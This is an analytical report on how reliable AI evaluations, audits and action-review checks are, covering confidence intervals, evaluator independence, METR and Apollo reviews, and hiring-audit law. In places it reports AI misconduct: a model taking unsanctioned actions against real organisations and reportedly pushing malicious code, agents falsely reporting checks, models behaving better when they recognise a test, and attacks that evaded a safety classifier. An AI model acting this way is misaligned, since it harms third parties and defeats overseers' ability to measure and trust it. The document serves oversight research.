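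Three successes in four is a detection rate of 75%, but four trials say little about the true rate. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate *p* at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.19

1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

The interval runs from 19% to 99%, so the result is consistent with a search that misses four in five incidents and with one that misses almost none. With 30 successes in 40 trials, the rate would still be 75%, but the interval would narrow to between 59% and 87%.

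Comparing evaluators requires even more trials. If a team with full access finds three of four planted flaws and a team with limited access finds one of four, a gap at least that large would arise about half the time (34 times in 70) even if access had no effect.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Checking whether a search finds known incidents is a kind of planted test, and finding four out of four gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 100% for the detection rate. The real uncertainty is larger because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, with the same mistaken internet connection, and a search could catch every incident of that type but miss other types.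 If Anthropic had hidden 50 varied, staged incidents among the transcripts and the search had found 48, the interval would have been 86% to 99.5%.

Repeating the same trial improves an estimate's precision less than adding a new one. AuditBench ran 896 investigations with each tool, which would give a margin of about 3 percentage points around the 35.5% if they were all independent. But the detection rate varied by behaviour. The agent using ordinary chat found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 investigations and excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If every investigation of the same behaviour had the same result, there would be only 14 independent trials, and the margin would be about 25 points. The true margin is between the two. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than this suggests, because every tool was tested on the same models.

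### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, an evaluator can run the tests correctly and report the results truthfully but still be wrong about how the model behaves outside tests.

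The UK institute's cybersecurity test shows how hard it is to tell whether a model behaves better because of better training or because it is aware of being evaluated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%, with an interval of 10% to 36%). Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which of the two explains the improvement.

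In an invented example, a model describes the situation as a test in 60% of runs. It misbehaves in 2% of those runs and 10% of the others, so the evaluator measures an overall rate of 5.2%. In real work, where nothing looks like a test, the rate might be 10%, almost twice as high.

Even the 10% isn't a safe estimate, because the model may recognise a test without saying so, and the runs in which it mentions a test may differ in other ways. Evaluators could get a better estimate by writing two versions of each task and choosing between them at random for each run. One version would have obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder company names, and the other would be built from records of real work. If the model misbehaves more in the realistic version, awareness of the test was suppressing the behaviour. If it behaves equally well in both, better training is the likelier explanation, provided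 the realistic version is convincing. To check that, evaluators could ask the model in separate sessions to tell the realistic tasks from real ones. If it does no better than guessing, it probably couldn't tell during the test either.

Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate. A model that treats its environment as a simulation may attack a system it would leave alone in real work, so it could behave more safely in the realistic version of the test.

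### Comparing test results with behaviour after release

A test has predictive validity if its results predict how a model behaves once people are using it. There is little evidence on whether alignment tests have it. Some comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work or other people's. METR used an unredacted copy of the report and other material from the company.

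METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning the chance that the assessment would detect misaligned behaviour if it existed. METR (2026) thought evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) might have weakened the results, and pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. The assessment may also have missed similar cases that nobody has found yet.

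METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible, but evidence from public use comes too late to inform the decision to release. A few weeks without a major incident also can't rule out rare accidents, or a model that would misbehave only when it had a better opportunity.

Developers could measure how well their tests predict real behaviour by counting mild misbehaviour, which is common enough to measure. For example, a coding agent might say that it ran a check when it didn't. Before release, the developer would use its tests to predict how often this will happen in real sessions, and give the prediction to an outsider. After release, reviewers would examine a random sample of sessions. If the developer predicted 2 cases per 1,000 sessions and reviewers found 60 in 10,000,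 the estimated real rate would be 6 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.7), three times the prediction.

The comparison is more informative with more models. If test results were unrelated to behaviour in real use, the two would still rank three models in the same order 1 time in 6, but five models only 1 time in 120. Even tests that predict mild misbehaviour well might miss severe misbehaviour, because a model has more reason to hide an attack on its developer than a skipped check.

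### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Some of these arguments establish only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

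Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 30% of misaligned models, together they miss 9% when their misses are unrelated, but 30% when they miss the same models. Evaluation awareness could undermine both the alignment assessment and the good record of earlier models, since part of that record comes from tests. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

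After reviewing this case, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed in October, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the models of July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

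A judgement that relies on a model's limited capabilities stops holding as models improve, and it requires measuring those capabilities, which is getting harder. Before Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

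In November, METR published a second review, this time with much more access, of the danger that AI will automate AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An outside reviewer can therefore agree with a company's overall conclusion and still find a possible failure in its warning system.

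Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The assessment also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to accept one of them without seeing the evidence.

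### How much a clean result should reassure anyone

If an evaluator never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds of a serious flaw by the evaluator's miss rate. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of such a flaw, the odds are 1 to 9. An evaluator who detects 58% of these flaws has a miss rate of 42%. If that evaluator finds none, the odds fall to 0.42 to 9, or a chance of about 4.5%.

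The calculation requires a detection rate, which nobody has measured for most evaluators. If the only evidence is that an evaluator found three of four planted flaws, its detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The chance of a flaw after a clean result would then be between about 0.1% and 8%. At the upper end, the company has learned almost nothing from the evaluation. A published clean result should therefore include the evaluator's record on planted flaws of the same kind and the number of trials.

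A second evaluator's failure to find a problem adds little evidence if both evaluators use the same methods. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their agent transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through long, invented scenarios. The agent then found excessive deference in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 without the transcripts, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60. If two evaluators worked separately, one with each approach, at least one of them would find the deference about 74% of the time and the animal-welfare behaviour about 97% of the time, both higher than either evaluator would achieve alone.

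Clean results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding that depends on a certain monitor would be withdrawn when the company replaces that monitor.

### Turning the conditions for good evaluation into experiments

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter that sets out five conditions for credible work inside AI companies. The conditions are reasonable, but each relies on a prediction about what makes an evaluation better. Tests with deliberately planted problems could check most of these predictions.

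| Condition | How to test whether it matters |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they write | Compare how evaluators with and without ties to a company rate the same evidence |
| Companies host several organisations with different expertise | Count the planted flaws that only one of them finds |
| Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms | Ask outside experts to judge a report with and without the redacted evidence |
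| Companies can't retaliate | Compare the findings of evaluators whose funding is secure with those whose contract is up for renewal |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Vary access at random while teams examine the same planted models |

*Frontier AI Auditing* organises similar ideas into four assurance levels. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the next level, they get more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and assess the whole organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

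These levels describe what auditors do and see, but it still has to be shown that auditors at a higher level find more problems. In AuditBench, access to a model's internals did not always help. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only sent it text. The tools that used internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and with the weaker method of discouraging confessions, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. One such tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

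Embedded evaluators may still find flaws that this agent missed, because they could read training records and question staff, and the agent could do neither. A record of what a company rewarded during training could reveal a flaw that no amount of prompting would. The result does show that "more access" is too vague to be a safeguard. An experiment could randomly assign some teams only a chat interface, others the model's internals, and others the training records and interviews with staff. It would need about 90 models in each group to pick up a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 70%. The AuditBench models are public, so evaluators can practise on them, but a blind test needs new ones.

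METR's own work in 2026 covers a similar range of access. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. By November it was seeing extensive internal data. Comparing METR's findings can't show what the access contributed, because the models and the questions changed along with it.

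### Testing claims instead of looking for anything wrong

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower job for embedded evaluators, who would try to verify or falsify the safety claims a developer states. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims about subversion that its team will examine at OpenAI.

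Stating the claims shows which test could refute each one. The best way to test the claim that subversive reasoning would be detected is to insert staged examples of it into the company's records and count how many the company's monitors flag. Testing the claim that strong tests find no tendency towards subversion requires a model with that tendency planted in it, to see whether the same tests would expose it.

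The claim that no model ever attempted subversion during internal use is much harder to verify, although a single example would refute it. If evaluators read a random 10,000 of a million sessions and find no attempts, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, which still allows attempts in up to 300 sessions. Evaluators should also search the most suspicious sessions, where they are more likely to find an example, and report that result separately.

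A developer might also state only claims it expects to survive testing, and a problem that no claim covers would go unexamined. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. It also recommends that assessors work continuously, report in detail at least every quarter, and have a clear route for escalating problems. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so readers should at least be able to learn which questions it could not ask.

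### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces part of METR's recent funding, through another organisation's grant programme, to a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

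Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts largely by machine, and a small team could do the same if it controlled the search and could check samples by hand. METR's staff size therefore matters less than whether it would have that control.

METR's published work is also evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does. METR told Anthropic that its case was far from adequate and that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold, which a captive reviewer probably wouldn't write. But METR also endorsed Anthropic's main conclusion both times, and nobody knows whether a less connected reviewer with the same evidence would have done so.

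Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and does not let staff evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest. A paid evaluator may worry about losing a client, and an unpaid one about offending a funder or losing access. Because neither arrangement guarantees independence, it makes sense to measure directly how each affects evaluators' judgement.

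One way to test evaluators for bias towards a developer is to change the developer's name on the evidence. Reviewers could rate the severity of 40 records of agent behaviour from several developers, with identifying details removed. Each record would be randomly labelled with Anthropic's name or another company's, and the reviewers would know that some names were false. If reviewers with ties to Anthropic rated records more leniently under its name, and reviewers without ties did not, the ties would be affecting their judgement. Reviewers might suppress their bias during an experiment, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one.

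The objection that a company can revoke an evaluator's access is the hardest to answer with an experiment. Ratings of anonymous records can't show what an evaluator would do when a damaging report might end its access. Only a legal right to keep that access, or a record of the evaluator keeping it after damaging reports, could answer the objection.

### Backchecks and lotteries for evaluators

A second team that backchecks an evaluator's tests would find any that the evaluator didn't run or reported wrongly. It would not find a flaw that both teams' methods miss, so backchecks work best together with planted flaws.

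Evaluators could help outsiders locate a failure by depositing sealed copies of their working notes and first draft with an outside body before the company sees anything. If a planted flaw appears nowhere in the notes, the evaluators failed to detect it. If it appears in the notes but not in the draft, they detected it but didn't report it. If it appears in the draft but not in the published version, or appears there in softer terms, the change was made during the company's review. Outsiders currently see only the published version.

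The last of these cases is worth checking because companies often see the text before it is published. METR drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.1 evaluation, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes, mostly to wording, and didn't change any of their conclusions. There's no particular reason to doubt this, but a sealed draft would let someone else confirm it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by government and the power to revoke accreditation. This body could also hold the sealed drafts and plant the flaws for these tests.

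Random assignment can test whether companies pick evaluators who find less. The outside body could give the same set of models with planted flaws to evaluators that companies had chosen and to others drawn by lot from an accredited list. If the chosen evaluators found 40% of the flaws and the others 60%, companies would be choosing weaker evaluators, whether or not they meant to. If the two groups found equal shares but the chosen evaluators published fewer of their findings, the problem would lie in reporting, and better testing methods wouldn't fix it. Access would also have to be assigned by lot. Otherwise a company could give the evaluators it chose a full set of records and the others only a chat window, and the results would reflect that difference in access as well as any difference in skill.

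## Checking whether AI audits change what companies do

Even an accurate report of a serious flaw prevents no harm if the company ignores the report or was about to fix the flaw anyway. To find out whether an audit changed anything, someone has to check what the company decided about each finding and estimate what it would have done without the audit.

### Following a finding to a decision

A simple log is enough for the first part. It records each finding, what the company already knew, how it responded and when, and the result of a retest. This is an invented entry:

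| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | March 3: the company deletes its agents' activity records after a week, before reviewers have read most of them |
| Prior knowledge | The company's list of known problems, sealed on March 1, doesn't mention this |
| Response | March 10: the head of infrastructure agrees to keep records for 90 days and cites the finding |
| Change | March 24: the new setting goes live |
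| Retest | June 2: the evaluator asks for 60-day-old records from 40 agents picked at random and receives 38 |

The log should record a company's response to each finding separately from any change it makes, because a company can agree to a fix and never make it. It can also dispute a finding or accept the risk, sometimes for good reasons, and the log should include those reasons. Someone outside the company should keep the log, since a company might leave out the findings it ignored.

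The retest has to use material the company hasn't seen. If the evaluator had asked again about the agents it examined in March, the company could have passed by keeping records for only those agents. A second retest some months later would show whether the fix still worked after the next change of model or software.

### Whether the company would have made the fix anyway

Before the evaluators start work, the company can give an outside body a sealed list of the problems it knows about and the fixes it has planned. If a finding is already on the list and the company fixes it in the month it had planned, the audit probably made no difference. If the fix was due in September and the company makes it in March, the audit brought it forward by six months. The benefit is the harm avoided in those six months, which may be much less than the total harm the fix prevents.

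A company that wants to look responsive might leave known problems off the list, so the outside body should compare it with dated internal records, such as engineers' task lists. If several companies without evaluators make the same fix in the same month as the audited company, a well-publicised accident is a more likely cause than the audit.

Randomly choosing which flaws to report first would give stronger evidence, at least for minor flaws. Suppose evaluators find 60 minor flaws, report a random 30 immediately and hold back the other 30 for 90 days. In that time, the company fixes 21 of the reported flaws and nine of the others. Reporting therefore raised the share fixed by 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 63. Nine of the 21 fixes would probably have happened anyway. Evaluators should never hold back a serious flaw, so this experiment can't show how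 companies respond to reports of serious flaws.

### Apollo's retest of Anthropic's automated review

The clearest recent example of a finding that led to a fix and a retest involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its "auto mode" uses a classifier for automated review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones the classifier would miss. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and Apollo retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

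The hardened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 2% matters more than it seems to because the classifier originally caught far more attacks than it missed. With a miss rate of 12%, it misses 120 of 1,000 attacks and catches 880. If hardening lets it catch 60 of those 120 but makes it miss about 18 of the 880, it now misses 78. If the original miss rate had been below about 4%, catching half of the missed attacks while losing 2% of the caught ones would have made the classifier worse.

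Those 78 misses give a miss rate of 7.8%, slightly above the published 7%. Rounding could explain the difference, or the classifier may have improved more on the attacks Anthropic had seen, if part of the fix was specific to them. The miss rate on the held-out set alone would measure the fix better, but Anthropic published only the combined figure.

The announcement also doesn't say how many attacks Apollo used. With 200 held-out attacks and an original miss rate of 12%, the reported changes would mean about 12 newly caught and four newly missed. If hardening had done nothing and each change was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8% of the time. With 400 attacks, the split would be about 24 to seven, and the probability would fall to 0.3%. So the result could be suggestive or convincing, depending on the number of attacks, which Anthropic could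 easily publish.

Apollo's findings contributed to the fix, since Anthropic says it hardened the classifier against the attacks Apollo had shared. But Anthropic's own staff were attacking the classifier in the months before the announcement and might have found some of the same weaknesses. A sealed list of known weaknesses would have shown which ones Anthropic had already found.

Anthropic commissioned the work and published the result in an announcement promoting auto mode as the new default. It might not have included a disappointing retest. Anthropic also doesn't report there whether hardening the classifier made it block more harmless actions, and blocking more actions overall is an easy way to lower a miss rate. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

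### Face-analysis companies named in public

Companies can also change their products after an audit they never asked for. In 2017, researchers tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies people as male or female from photographs. The audit, called Gender Shades, found that the software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies the following February.

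*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows, for each company, the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
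| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

The three named companies' overall error rates also fell, to between about 0.5% and 4.4%, compared with 6.6% at Kairos and 8.7% at Amazon. All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced theirs.

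This resembles a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some companies to a treatment and leave others as a comparison group. The treatment here was public criticism, which none of the companies had volunteered for, so the results can't be due to careful companies inviting auditors in.

The comparison is still weak. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so a difference-in-differences estimate is impossible. Amazon's gap might have fallen from 50 points or risen from 20. Kairos had also publicly responded to the first audit, so the audit had affected it too. With only five companies, even if a lottery had decided which three to name, those three would have had the three smallest gaps one time in ten by chance.

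The case also shows why an outsider should do the retest. IBM tested its new version on a set of photographs made to resemble the audit's and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the results in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the outside test counted every result.

It is much less clear whether the improvements reduced harm. Guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a suspect's face to a police photograph, and the US government's 2019 tests still found large racial differences in face matching. IBM's attempt to fix the problem also caused a new one, because it assembled a more varied collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had not agreed to their use in face recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft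 suspended sales to the police. Campaigners had cited the audit, but these decisions came during nationwide protests over racial justice, so the audit's contribution is impossible to isolate.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's experience suggests that legally requiring companies to commission audits is no more reliable than public criticism at changing what they do. The city's Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

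The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. For example, if it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law relies on applicants, competitors and other regulators to react.

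People can react to an audit only if they find the report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The search and a follow-up survey of the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

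### What a missing report means

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations. Outsiders can't see how either employer makes its decisions, so they can't conclude that 95% of the 267 employers were breaking the law.

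An employer without a report might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have completed an audit and kept it private, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Some of these employers are complying and others aren't. The share of covered employers that posted the required audit could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only the 14 that posted one did. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider can't tell from a missing report whether an employer is complying.

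Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but nobody checked these claims, and employers that did not reply may differ from those that did. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. A count of published reports would miss this change in behaviour.

The published reports may also be unrepresentative. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The students' search also left out an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

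Keeping a bad result private can make financial sense. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. If a law requires publication but neither protects nor penalises employers based on the result, those with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish.

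The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses a covered tool, so that a missing report would be informative. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If 60 of 300 employers that declared no covered tool turned out to have one, the rate of false declarations would be about 20%, with an interval of 16% to 25%. An AI law that requires outside evaluation only of dangerous models would need a similar declaration if it let developers decide which of their models were dangerous.

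### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP found, the agency had detected about 6% of them.

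DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that few employers were breaking the law. DCWP also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. It agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, staff training, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

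In August 2026, a legal briefing by Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the enforcement gaps as a current concern for employers, but the agency has changed considerably this year. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI.

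More staff should help DCWP find problems, but hiring them doesn't show that detection has improved. The comptroller could measure the improvement by repeating the original test with new calls to the helpline and a new sample of companies. If DCWP now found 12 of 17 problems, its detection would clearly have improved. That still wouldn't show whether the law reduces discrimination, because nobody has a count of the tools in use or of the people they wrongly reject.

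### The dispute over whether evaluations bind anyone

Some people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe think that evaluations of frontier models do more harm than good. They argue that finding a model dangerous matters only if a rule then stops the company from continuing, and that no such rule exists. As far as these critics know, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block or postpone a model. They also argue that evaluation takes up money and talented people that could go toward campaigning for binding rules.

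The critics also argue that developers should have to show a technology is safe when leading experts warn that it could cause human extinction. Evaluation instead lets development continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. These outsiders depend on the companies for access, and the critics say insiders have told them that evaluators risk losing it if they criticise a company publicly. Some of these critics work with groups that campaign for a ban on superintelligence and seek the same donations as evaluators, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

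Defenders reply that binding rules exist, including the EU's AI Act and laws in California and New York State, and that evaluators helped get such rules passed. A legislature can more easily require evaluations if people already know how to do them. The claim that no evaluation has forced a company to act also doesn't rule out voluntary changes. The UK and US institutes found problems that developers fixed before release, and Anthropic hardened its classifier after Apollo's attacks, in each case apparently without an order from a regulator.

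Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, defends evaluations because ignoring them leaves policymakers with no evidence at all, and because the first measurement is the most valuable, even if it is poor. Manheim concedes that scores often have no clear meaning, that models may have seen the test questions in training, and that companies frequently publish too little for anyone to interpret the results. Manheim's defense is conditional on a company's own policy or a law specifying what follows from a result.

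The two sides therefore agree that a finding has to lead to action. They disagree about whether findings already do, and about whether evaluation makes binding rules more or less likely. Evidence could answer both questions.

Findings that are expensive to act on would provide the most useful evidence. Suppose companies acted on 45 of 50 findings that cost less than $100,000 to fix, but on only one of ten that would have delayed a launch. The overall action rate would be 77%, but the critics would be right about the findings that matter most. Apollo's retest is weak evidence on this point because the fix also improved a product that Anthropic was about to promote. The evidence would be stronger if a company stated in advance which result would make it postpone a release, got that result, and postponed the release.

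Timing alone cannot show that a finding caused a costly decision. Anthropic announced its training delay the month after METR's critical review of its case on misalignment. The review may have contributed to the delay, but so may the summer's security incidents. Dated records of the discussions that led to the delay could show whether METR's conclusions came up and whether they changed anyone's mind.

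Researchers could test whether a law makes findings more binding by comparing how often companies act on similar findings before and after a duty to respond takes effect, with companies not yet subject to the duty as the comparison group. Judging by New York City's law, such a duty may achieve little if companies can decide whether it applies to them. If the action rate barely rose, the critics' main remedy would need more than a statute, whereas a sharp rise would mean that voluntary evaluation largely fails to meet Manheim's condition.

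Evaluators' dependence on companies should also have observable effects. A register of evaluation agreements could show whether companies renew access less often after a harsh report than after a mild one. Equal renewal rates would not be enough to show that evaluators are independent, since those who fear losing access may soften their reports. To check for this, researchers would also need to compare the published reports with sealed first drafts.

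The claim that evaluations delay regulation is the easiest to test with an experiment. Researchers could randomly give legislative staff one of two briefings on AI risk, identical except that one includes recent evaluation results. They would then ask which rules the staff would support and, a year later, check what their offices had done. If the results made staff less willing to support binding rules, evaluations would be contributing to the delay critics describe, even if every result was accurate. Some staff should receive alarming results and others reassuring ones, also at random, because a report that a model can't yet do something dangerous may affect them very differently from a report that it can.

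## Testing approval prompts and automated review of AI actions

An action limit's performance is easier to measure than an evaluator's because the limit takes effect without anyone having to respond to a finding. In tests published in 2026, people stopped between 14% and 76% of dangerous actions, and automated review stopped between 7% and 99%. The results vary so much mainly because the tests differed in what they counted as dangerous, how often dangerous actions appeared and what the reviewer could see.

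### How each check decides

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer approval prompts and then surveyed 115. Practitioners consider how risky and far-reaching the action is, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent and where it is running. How closely they look depends on trust, time pressure and what is at stake. A person can set a standing rule, for example that the agent may never spend money.

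Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes automated review in the company's coding agent. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip review. For the rest, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to wrongly approve an action. The classifier's first stage is a quick filter, tuned to be cautious, that clears most actions. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews it again and reasons in writing before deciding.

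The second stage reduces wrongful blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it cut the false-block rate from 8.5% with the filter alone to 0.4%. On 52 real dangerous actions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

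OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and needs review only for actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, weighing the user's intentions, the security policy and the likely damage, and approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Approval prompts would have required people to answer all 720 requests.

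Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, because Codex's automated reviewer approved an even larger share, 99.1%. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of all requests. To calculate the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer wrongly approves, a tester has to know which requests were dangerous, and the easiest way is to plant them.

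### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In the largest planted test so far, Anthropic paid 1,053 people, through a research vendor, to work with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The participants knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated review.

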